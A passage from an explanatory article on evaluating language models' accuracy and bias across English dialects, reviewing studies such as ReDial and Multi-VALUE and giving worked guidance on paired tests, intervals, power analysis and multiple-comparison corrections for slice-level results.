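| Appalachian English | 70.9 | 83.2 | 85.7 | 97.2 | 68.7 |
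| Southern English (US) | 69.2 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 97.2 | 69.8 |
| African American English | 67.7 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 97.0 | 69.2 |
| Indian English | 68.1 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 96.5 | 68.8 |
| Singaporean English | 66.5 | 79.8 | 84.6 | 96.1 | 68.7 |

Most of the drops are small. GPT-4o mini lost 1.9 points on BoolQ, 0.7 on SciQ and 2.3 on MMLU when the questions were in AAE. On BoolQ and SciQ, all three models did worst in Singaporean English. (Each dialect figure covers only the questions that the rules changed, while the Standard English figures cover nearly all questions, which may explain the odd result for Chicano English on MMLU.)

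Pan and colleagues also looked at just the questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English. The drops were much larger on these questions. The largest was 21.6 points, for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English.

However, Gemma's overall accuracy on MMLU was 34.1% in both Standard and Singaporean English. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky, and the model may not repeat a lucky answer when the question changes in any way. The 21.6 points therefore mostly reflect how unstable the model's answers were. GPT-4o mini is a better guide to the effect of dialect. Of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly in Standard English, it got 7.7% wrong in AAE and 11.2% wrong in Singaporean English.

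### Letting a model rewrite the questions

A language model can change vocabulary and phrasing, which the rules don't change. For *EnDive* (2025), Gupta, Cheung and colleagues gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each dialect and had it rewrite questions from 12 benchmarks in AAE and in Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Singaporean English. They discarded rewrites that shared too many word sequences with the original. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 for faithfulness to the original, fluency and level of formality. The average ratings were at least 6.02 out of 7.

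The results vary so much between benchmarks that dialect can hardly be the only cause. These are some of the accuracies of DeepSeek-V3, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Standard English, direct | AAE, direct | Standard English, step by step | AAE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 90.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 89.5 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| WSC (whom a pronoun refers to) | 81.7 | 54.8 | 88.4 | 51.6 |
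| MBPP (programming) | 85.9 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 86.5 |

On MBPP, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by more than 11 points in Standard English and raised it slightly in AAE. There is no obvious reason why a dialect would help a model write code. The difference may come from how the software parsed the answers, or from which questions the filter kept.

The drop of almost 29 points on GSM8K also calls for caution, because it shrinks to about 6 points when the model reasons step by step. Much of the drop may therefore depend on whether the model works through the problem first. In FLUKE, the suite of 17 changes, rewriting GSM8K questions in Singlish changed only about 3% of the results, but in EnDive, DeepSeek-V3 lost 38 points on GSM8K in Singaporean English when it answered directly.

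A model's rewrite can also contain too little of the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* compared model-written AAE with AAE written or spoken by people. Overall, the models used double negatives and the habitual "be" less often than people did, with GPT-4o falling furthest short on double negatives. A slice written by GPT-4o may therefore contain few of the sentences most likely to cause errors. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model, had difficulty identifying and producing dialects.

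### ReDial: 1,216 questions rewritten by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues had people who speak AAE rewrite the questions instead. They describe the resulting benchmark, ReDial, in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). It contains 1,216 pairs from seven existing benchmarks and covers programming, logic, mathematics and planning. (The researchers call the planning questions "integrated" tasks, because they combine the other three skills.)

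Thirteen people who identified themselves as proficient speakers of AAE rewrote the questions, and those who worked on programming questions had a background in computer science. They had to make each question sound natural to them without changing numbers, units, names, equations or code. They could not use AI tools, and the annotation software blocked copying and pasting.

The questions then went through three checks:

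1. Another AAE speaker read each version and edited anything that sounded unnatural.
2. People who do not speak AAE checked that the essential information was still there.
3. GPT-4o judged three times whether each version was a valid paraphrase. If it answered "no" all three times, a person inspected the question. GPT-4o could not reject a question on its own.

Faulty questions went back to AAE speakers, and the process continued until every question passed.

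One planning question lists six steps for a first fishing trip and how long each takes, such as ten minutes to drive to the shop. Some steps must wait for others, but buying a fishing pole and buying bait can happen at the same time. The model has to find the shortest possible total time, which is 80 minutes, compared with 85 if all six steps are done one after another. The Standard English version contains rules such as "Step 1 must precede step 2." The AAE version of that rule is "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin' the 2."

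### ReDial's results

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models between September and December 2024. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly or programs that passed all their tests. When the models answered directly, the mean pass rate fell from 59.7% in Standard English to 52.9% in African American English.

| Task | Pairs | Standard English | AAE | Drop in points |
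|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 314 | 63.2% | 56.3% | 6.9 |
| Logic | 362 | 62.2% | 56.4% | 5.8 |
| Mathematics | 300 | 76.8% | 70.6% | 6.2 |
| Planning | 240 | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 |
| All | 1,216 | 59.7% | 52.9% | 6.8 |

(The study's own summary tables have the headings for logic and mathematics the wrong way round. The rows above follow its detailed results, which match the totals.)

The models differed widely. This table gives the pass rates of six of them on all tasks, in per cent, with the drop in points:

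| Model | Standard English, direct | AAE, direct | Drop | Standard English, step by step | AAE, step by step | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 70.6 | 59.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 |
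| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 1.6 |

OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, so the researchers did not also ask it to think step by step. Llama 3 8B was the only one of the 13 models without a statistically significant drop. It answered almost none of the planning questions correctly in either variety, so its score on those questions could hardly fall.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop for GPT-4o but increased it for GPT-4. Lin and colleagues also asked models to rephrase each question in Standard English before answering it. This generally raised scores in both varieties, but AAE scores stayed below the original Standard English scores.

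Most of GPT-4o's 11.6-point drop comes from the planning questions. When it answered directly, its pass rate on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%, which accounts for 113 of the 141 questions it lost overall. On the other three tasks together, its pass rate fell by about 3 points.

When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o passed 76.2% of the planning questions in Standard English and 66.2% in AAE. The request made little difference in Standard English but more than doubled the score in AAE. GPT-4o may have worked through the steps without being asked when a question was in Standard English, and answered more quickly when it sounded casual. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, the model could handle the dialect better than its direct answers suggest.

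o1-preview lost accuracy mainly on logic questions. It correctly answered 81.0% of questions from the LogicBench benchmark in Standard English and 71.5% in AAE. That drop accounts for 19 of the 32 questions it lost overall. Its programming score did not fall. Logic questions depend on exact wording, so they are also where a rewrite is most likely to change the correct answer by accident.

### What else could explain the drop

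The checks were thorough, but some faulty questions may remain. In one mathematics question that Lin and colleagues use to illustrate GPT-4o's errors, a man sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. In the AAE version, he then sold 5 more boxes of gingerbread on Sunday than on Saturday, and "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more boxes of pie than on Saturday, which contradicts the stated difference of 4. The researchers count this as an error, but the question only makes sense if "15 more" means "another 15", and that ambiguity doesn't come from AAE grammar.

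The speakers also rewrote the instructions, including those on how to present the answer. For example, GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name for the function. This would annoy a user, but the program itself may have been correct.

The rewriting also changed more than the dialect. The AAE questions are more casual than the originals, and any rewording of a public benchmark question could lower the score of a model that had memorised it. ReDial has no third version in which people reworded the questions in casual Standard English. Comparing the AAE scores with scores on such a version would show how much of the drop is due to the dialect.

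The writers were also a narrow group. The 11 of 13 who described themselves to the researchers were all between 23 and 35 years old and had university degrees, and only two were women.

These results are from models that have since been replaced several times, and none of the accuracy figures in this section comes from a frontier model released in 2026. The small drop for o1-preview suggests that newer reasoning models may do better than GPT-4o did, but confirming this would require testing them on questions that dialect speakers have written. Since ReDial is public, newer models may also have seen its questions in training, so a good score on it would be weaker evidence that they handle dialects well.

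### Why rules and speakers give different results

Lin and colleagues also tried to reproduce the drop with software. First, they added typing errors to the Standard English questions until their perplexity was similar to that of the AAE versions. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text. For Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity was 9.4 on the Standard English questions and 17.5 on the AAE versions. The two larger of the three models tested did worse on AAE than on the misspelt text, so unfamiliar text in general does not explain the whole drop.

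They then used the Multi-VALUE rules to add AAE grammar to the questions at four densities, up to the maximum. Scores generally fell as the density rose. But even at the highest density, the scores of four of the five models in this test dropped much less than on the speakers' versions. The fifth, a small model called Phi-3 Mini, did worse on the rule-based questions.

Part of the difference is phrasing. The researchers found that "up" was among the five words that best distinguish the two halves of ReDial, along with "gon" and "gotta". "Up" is not usually considered a feature of AAE, but the speakers had often replaced phrases such as "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", a change no grammar rule would produce.

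Ziems and colleagues had found the opposite, that the rules exaggerated the drop. They tested BERT on questions about short passages and scored it by how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. BERT scored 77.2 in Standard English, 70.8 on Indian English questions made by the rules, and 72.3 after speakers corrected those questions.

The two findings are compatible because the speakers had different tasks. In Multi-VALUE, they corrected software-generated sentences, which removed the software's mistakes but gave them little reason to add new words or phrases. In ReDial, they could rewrite everything except the facts. Rule-based questions can therefore be too hard in one way, because they contain errors and unnaturally many dialect features, and too easy in another, because their vocabulary is standard. This means evaluators can't assume that results on these questions are a best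 or worst case for the dialect's speakers.

### Separating grammar from vocabulary

Multi-VALUE changes the grammar and keeps the vocabulary. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) does almost the reverse and tests slang from Australian and Indian English. Examples include the Indian English verb "prepone", which means to move an event to an earlier time, and the Australian "far out", which expresses surprise or praise.

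The researchers collected 377 slang phrases, 313 Australian and 64 Indian, with example sentences from Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary written by its users. One native speaker of each variety of English checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 1,492 further examples. In each test the researchers removed the slang phrase from a sentence, and the model had to fill the gap.

Seven small models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, produced the missing phrase correctly about 2% of the time. A hint that the answer was slang from a certain variety raised this to 4%. When the models chose from four phrases instead, they were right 49% of the time.

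The 2% is no measure of whether the models understand slang. Many words fit the gap in "..., I can't believe how much that concert ticket cost!", and the test accepted only "far out". The multiple-choice result is more informative. Guessing would give 25%, so the models recognised some of the slang but by no means all of it. They chose correctly 54% of the time for Indian English and 44% for Australian English. This is a reminder that the ranking of dialects can depend on what the evaluator changes. In the grammar test by Pan and colleagues, Indian English was one of the harder varieties. (The models differed too, and 64 Indian phrases is a small sample.)

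*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) suggests that vocabulary can matter a great deal. The researchers used recordings and transcripts of people who had put standard Japanese sentences into their own dialect. The collection covers 20 dialects in two sets of sentences. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters translated both the standard and the dialect versions into English. The researchers chose translation because a model can reply plausibly to a sentence it has not understood, such as by asking "Was it good?" after someone mentions eating an unfamiliar food, but it cannot translate the sentence without knowing the word.

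They divided the score for the dialect sentences by the score for the standard ones, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the dialect made no difference:

| Input | Ratio by shared word sequences (BLEU) | Ratio by similarity of meaning (BLEURT) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Speech | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.88 to 0.93 |

The two columns show how much the choice of measure matters. Models lost 14% to 27% of their score on dialect text when scored on shared word sequences, but only 4% to 10% when scored on meaning. The ratios for speech are less reliable, because people recorded the dialect sentences and a computer voice read the standard ones.

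A few dialects were much harder than the rest even in writing, including Tsugaru and Akita, from the north of Japan's main island. Mizumoto and colleagues think the reason is that these dialects often use words that are uncommon in standard Japanese. For example, a Tsugaru speaker may say "taigi" where standard Japanese has "mendokusai" (annoying). They did not test the effect of vocabulary separately from that of grammar.

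An evaluator could separate the effects of a dialect's grammar and vocabulary by preparing four versions of each question: one in Standard English, one with only the dialect's grammar, one with only its vocabulary, and one with both. If the model does badly only on the version with both, the two difficulties add up or make each other worse. Speakers of the dialect would have to check the two mixed versions, because dialect words in Standard English grammar can sound unnatural.

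### Double negatives that mean a single negation

In Standard English, two negatives usually cancel out, so "He doesn't have no money" would mean that he has some. AAE and many other varieties allow negative concord, in which a speaker marks one negation in two or more places.

*VALUE* (2022), the predecessor of Multi-VALUE, describes a rule that turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". Both sentences mean that he has no camera. The second negative can attach only to an indefinite noun such as "a camera", not a definite one such as "the camera". The negative verb can also move to the front. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gives the example "don't nobody know what I had", which means "nobody knows what I had".

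This habit is old, and *DrawL* (2024) lists about 30 varieties in which it is common, including those of Appalachia, Newfoundland, East Anglia and the southwest of England.

A model that applies the Standard English rule, under which two negatives cancel, to negative concord will reverse the meaning. Suppose a worker has an eight-hour shift that includes an optional hour of breaks, and a question about him includes the sentence "He don't take no breaks." He works eight hours, but a model that cancels the negatives concludes that he does take his breaks and answers seven. Lin and colleagues list such sentences as one source of errors in ReDial's logic questions, and Ziems and colleagues saw models change a correct "yes" or "no" to its opposite when the question contained negative concord.

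Evaluators can test for this by asking "Does he have a camera?" about three short texts. The answer is "no" for the first two, "He doesn't have a camera" and "He don't have no camera". The third is an AAE sentence meaning that he does have one, so a model can't pass by always answering "no". If the model fails only on the second text, the double negative is the likely cause.

Two practical points follow:

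- The answer key should come from the Standard English original or from a speaker of the dialect. An evaluator who works it out from the dialect text by the rules of Standard English will mark correct answers as wrong.
- Some sentences are ambiguous even to people. Pan and colleagues note that a listener may take a double negative either way depending on the context, so speakers should see the full question and evaluators should drop the items they disagree on.

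### Lower accuracy and prejudiced judgements

The tests so far measure whether a model gives dialect speakers correct answers. A model's assessment of a person can also depend on how that person writes, and measuring this requires a different test.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts such as tweets, in either AAE or Standard English, and asked for predictions about the writers. The prompts did not mention race, so any difference in the predictions had to come from the text. The researchers used both pairs of texts with the same meaning and texts with different meanings, then applied the method to decisions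 about employment and criminal justice. They found that dialect affected the models' decisions.

Later studies have extended the method. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measured both covert bias, where the model sees only the dialect, and overt bias, where the prompt names the group. In the overt test, all the models associated African Americans with unfavourable traits. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate people on a scale based on their tweets, shown either one at a time or in pairs with the same meaning. The models showed more bias when they saw the tweets in pairs. This matters for anyone who uses a model to rank job applicants, because ranking involves comparing them.

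A test of prejudice checks whether a model's judgement of an author changes when only the dialect of the text changes. Unlike a test of accuracy, it has no correct answer to compare the model's answers with, since nobody can tell from a dialect whether someone is intelligent or honest.

Neither result can substitute for the other, because a model could solve every ReDial question in AAE and still recommend worse jobs for people who write in AAE, or it could treat AAE and Standard English writers alike and still get more questions wrong in AAE. Evaluators can measure both with the same pairs of questions by first asking the model for the answer and then, in a separate conversation, asking it to judge the person who wrote the question.

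## Calculating and reporting accuracy for each slice

Any measured gap comes from a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different gap. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the gap's uncertainty before reporting it. The right calculation depends on whether each changed question is paired with its own original question.

### A paired test, worked through

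Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, first in their original form and then reworded. It gets 700 of the originals right. On the reworded versions, it gets 70 of those 700 wrong and 40 of the other 300 right.

| | Reworded: correct | Reworded: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: correct | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Original: incorrect | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, a gap of 3 points. The uncertainty depends on f, the share of pairs that flipped (110 of 1,000, or 0.11), on the gap d (0.03), and on the number of pairs n:

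standard error = √((f − d²) / n) = √((0.11 − 0.0009) / 1,000) = 0.0104

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap, which here gives a range of about 1 to 5 points. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If the rewording made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and we would expect about 55 of each. The statistic is

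(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.18

With no true gap, a value this large would occur about 4 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.004).

An evaluator who treats the two scores as results from separate sets of questions gets a different answer:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) = 0.0208

The interval is now 3 points plus or minus 4, so it includes zero. The unpaired calculation counts the variation in difficulty between questions as noise. In a paired test most of that variation cancels out, because a hard question is usually hard in both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this gain in precision as "free", since it requires no extra questions. The evaluator in this example would need two separate sets of nearly 4,000 questions each to get the same precision without pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general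 for the same reason.

### Why losses among correct answers look larger

The model in the example lost 70 of its 700 correct answers, which is 10%. This is also a true statement about the test, but it describes something other than the 3-point gap. The two are related as follows:

gap = (share originally correct × loss rate) − (share originally incorrect × gain rate)

= (0.70 × 10%) − (0.30 × 13.3%) = 7 − 4 = 3 points

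An evaluator who keeps only the questions whose original version the model got right removes the second half of this formula. Accuracy on the originals is then always 100%, so accuracy on the changed questions can only be equal or lower. If the model had lost 55 correct answers and gained 55, its overall accuracy would not have changed, but the loss rate would still be 7.9%.

Lucky answers and variation between runs add to the loss rate. If the evaluator reruns the original questions and the model misses 24 of the 700 it answered correctly before, the background rate to compare with the 10% is 3.4%.

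The loss rate is still useful for estimating how often a user who would have got a correct answer gets a wrong one because of the wording. But it needs its own label, and the gain rate should appear next to it. The answer change rate for negated questions is conditional in the same way as the loss rate.

Pan and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy fell by up to 20%, a figure that comes from questions the models had originally answered correctly. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English, the study's counts imply that the model lost about 850 correct answers and gained about 850 others, so its overall accuracy did not change.

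### Checking the Chicano English result

The formula can also help detect figures that can't come from the same set of questions. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% on MMLU in Standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, a fall of 6.1 points. Yet only 4.8% of its originally correct answers became wrong. On matched questions, its accuracy could fall by at most 0.715 × 4.8, or 3.4 points, even if none of its wrong answers became correct.

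The mismatch arises because the Standard English figure covers 11,672 questions and the Chicano English one only the 6,772 that the grammar rules changed.

The study's appendix gives the counts needed to calculate a matched figure. It lists 4,506 correct answers in the row for Chicano English. The caption does not make clear whether these are answers to the Standard English or the dialect versions, but the numbers fit only Standard English. If they were answers to the dialect versions, an accuracy of 65.4% on 6,772 questions would give about 4,429 correct answers, not 4,506. The other rows also fit Standard English. For Gemma 2B on BoolQ, the count in the Singaporean row is 6,655 of 9,323, or 71.4%, which is close to its Standard English score of 71.3% and far from its Singaporean score of 66.5%.

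On the 6,772 changed questions, GPT-4o mini therefore scored 66.5% in Standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, a gap of about 1.1 points on the same questions. Another table in the appendix, which includes the unchanged questions, supports this. It shows a fall of 0.7 points over all 11,672 questions, or about 80 answers. A fall of 1.1 points over 6,772 questions is also just under 80 answers.

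The same calculation for all six dialects, again for GPT-4o mini on MMLU, gives:

| Variety | Questions changed | Reported gap | Matched gap | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | 6,772 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 4.8% |
| Appalachian English | 9,776 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 6.2% |
| Southern English (US) | 11,193 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.6% |
| African American English | 11,182 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 7.7% |
| Indian English | 11,554 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.2% |
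| Singaporean English | 11,612 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 11.2% |

Chicano English has the largest gap of the six dialects in the reported figures but the smallest in the matched figures. The matched result agrees with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that performance fell least in this dialect. The questions changed by the Chicano English rules were harder to begin with, which explains most of the reported 6.1-point gap. The error nearly disappears for Indian and Singaporean English because their rules changed almost every question.

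### Points, ratios and averages

A gap in percentage points does not show how much worse the errors have become. These three invented models all have a gap of 3 points:

| Original accuracy | Changed accuracy | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 67% | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.70 | 1.03 |

The first model's errors become two and a half times as common, which matters a lot if each error has serious consequences. The ratio of accuracies makes this model look almost unaffected and the third look much worse. Evaluators should report both accuracies and the gap in points, so that readers can calculate either ratio. They should be wary of any ratio when a score is close to chance.

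Averages over several slices depend on the weights. In the earlier example of 950 ordinary and 50 negated questions, the overall accuracy of 87.5% gives every question the same weight. Weighting the two groups equally gives 65%. If 20% of the questions that users ask contain a negation, the best estimate of their experience is

(0.80 × 90) + (0.20 × 40) = 80%

Evaluators should state which weights they used and why, and the separate results should accompany any average.

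Another summary is worst-slice accuracy, the model's accuracy on the slice where it does worst. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. But the lowest score usually underestimates the model's true accuracy on that slice, because chance partly determines which slice comes last. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten slices and each slice has 50 questions, the lowest score will average about 71%. With 500 questions per slice, it will average about 77%. Two models' worst-slice scores are therefore comparable only if the slices are the same and have enough questions.

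### Small slices

The 40% on negated questions in the example above comes from only 50 questions, and its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%.

The usual formula for an interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and assumes that the result would follow a bell curve if evaluators repeated the test. This is a poor assumption for small slices. If a model answers all 20 questions in a slice correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as though no uncertainty remained. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against CLT-based intervals for fewer than a few hundred questions.

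Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare methods for tests with fewer than 100 questions. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws new samples from the evaluator's own data, often produces inaccurate intervals at this size. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method to suit the data and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It also favours intervals for the difference within each item, as in the paired example.

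For a small paired slice, evaluators can add one loss and one gain to the counts before calculating the interval. They can also replace McNemar's statistic with an exact test, which calculates the probability of the observed split between losses and gains, assuming each flip is independent and equally likely to be either.

### Several paraphrases of one question

Five paraphrases of one question provide less information than five separate questions, because a model that fails on one paraphrase is more likely to fail on the others. For such data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit.

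The effect can be large. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the example came from 200 questions with five paraphrases each, and the changes in score for paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would increase by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The interval would then be about 1.7 times as wide, from −0.5 to 6.5 points, and would include zero. The 1,000 pairs would be worth about 333 independent ones. Clustering does not remove the need for enough questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that intervals based on a bell curve also failed with small clustered datasets.

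### When a language model marks the answers

If a judge model grades answers to dialect questions more strictly than answers to Standard English ones, the resulting difference in scores will appear in the paired calculation as a weakness of the tested model. Adding more questions will make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

Researchers often check a judge against a sample of human marks, report high agreement, and then run tests on the judge's marks alone. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". With right-or-wrong marks, high agreement did not entirely remove the risk.

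Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human marks to correct the result. Suppose the judge's marks show a gap of 5 points over 1,000 pairs, and people mark a random 200 of these pairs. On those 200, the gap is 6 points by the judge's marks and 4 by the human marks. The judge's marks overstate the gap by 2 points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 pairs is 3 points. The interval also has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which is based on only 200 pairs.

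### How many questions a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap that really exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to choose the number of questions by a power analysis where possible. For a paired test at the usual 5% level and with 80% power, the approximate number of pairs is

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

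Here f is again the share of pairs that flip and d is the gap, both as fractions. You can estimate f from a small trial run.

| True gap | Pairs needed if 11% flip | Pairs needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,630 | 15,690 |
| 3 points | 950 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 340 | 620 |
| 10 points | 80 | 150 |

Detecting a gap one-third as large takes about nine times as many pairs. A benchmark of a few hundred questions can therefore reveal a large weakness with negation, but it will often miss a dialect gap of 2 or 3 points.

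*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that power calculators are easy to misuse. Evaluators need 1,028 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 65% and 60% accuracy when the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.30. Three of the five formulas and tools in the paper's comparison return the number per group for an unpaired test. Users who multiply that number by one minus the correlation get half of what they need. With 514 questions, their chance of detecting the difference is about 51%.

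### Testing many slices

At the 5% level, a slice with no true gap has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. With 20 such slices, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 slices, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. The paraphrase result in the worked example, with a p-value of 0.004, would no longer be significant.

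The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to limit the average share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. They find the last p-value below its limit, then report that result and every one before it. If the paraphrase result ranked fourth, its limit would be 0.01 and it would pass.

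Either correction requires a fixed list of tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to a stated set of primary tests and labelled the others exploratory. An evaluator who writes this list before seeing the results cannot quietly drop slices with no significant result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it good practice for researchers to preregister, which means agreeing on their approach before collecting data.

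### JANUS checks slices that came from a search

Slice discovery makes the problem worse, because the evaluator selects a slice for its high error rate and then reports that same error rate. Chance helped to put the slice at the top, so the figure is too high on average. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a procedure called JANUS that checks such patterns before anyone reports them:

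1. Fix a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is longer than the median, before looking at the errors.
2. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. For each property, calculate the difference in error rate between the discovery questions that have it and those that do not.
4. Shuffle the yes/no labels among the questions, keeping the number of each the same, and repeat the calculation. These shuffled properties, called decoys, have no real connection with the errors, so they show how large a difference chance alone can produce.
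5. Set a threshold for the size of the difference. The share of decoys above it, multiplied by the number of real properties, estimates how many real properties would pass by chance. Choose the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10% of the number that do pass.
6. Recalculate the difference for those properties on the holdout set. Report a property only if the same group still has the higher error rate and the difference is at least 10 points.

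Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. At the decoys' pass rate, we would expect 10 × 4/200 = 0.2 real properties to pass by chance, about 3% of the 6 that did, so the threshold is acceptable.

The researchers first tried JANUS on 160 questions with a built-in difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a project's renewal code in a set of linked tables. Half of the questions needed one lookup, from the project to its code. The other half needed three, from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, then to the code. The model's error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions. In one error, the model answered with the vendor's identifier, which was the result of the first lookup.

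JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. Four of the five were combinations that included a long chain, so they amount to the same finding. The fifth was a lower error rate when the necessary rows were near the end of their tables. The difference for long chains was 67 points on the discovery set and 48 on the holdout set.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on two public benchmarks. It tested 7 properties on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires facts from several paragraphs, and 41 properties on 115 questions from LongBench v2, which asks about long documents. SliceLine, a slice discovery program, found groups with high error rates on both benchmarks, including one on LongBench v2 where the model got 93% wrong. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property had a difference of 36 points on the discovery set but only 5 on the holdout set.

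The absence of confirmed patterns does not show that the errors on these benchmarks were random. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of the same sizes with one real pattern in each, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it:

| Simulated test | Questions | True difference of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
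| MuSiQue | 150 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS would therefore miss most weaknesses of the size reported for dialects. With so few questions, the AAE drop of 6.8 points in ReDial would almost never pass. This is partly because JANUS compares different questions with each other, which is less precise than comparing pairs, and partly because it requires a difference of 10 points on the holdout set. Even with unlimited questions, a true difference of exactly 10 points would pass that check only about half the time.

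A rare slice needs far more data than a common one. The researchers give an approximate formula that covers only the holdout check. If the error rate is 40% outside the slice and 55% inside it, the formula gives about 280 holdout questions for an 80% chance of passing when half of the questions belong to the slice, and about 1,470 when only 5% do.

The decoys did not outperform standard methods. With the same holdout check and a 10% limit, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six patterns as JANUS in the linked tables and none on the benchmarks. When the errors were shuffled to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. On LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%. An evaluator can reasonably use Benjamini–Hochberg for the first selection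 and keep JANUS's fixed list and holdout check.

### Official guidance on reporting by group

Official guidance currently covers uncertainty more fully than subgroups. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for standard errors or intervals with every result. Its closest instruction on slices is to identify the components of what a test measures and measure them separately.

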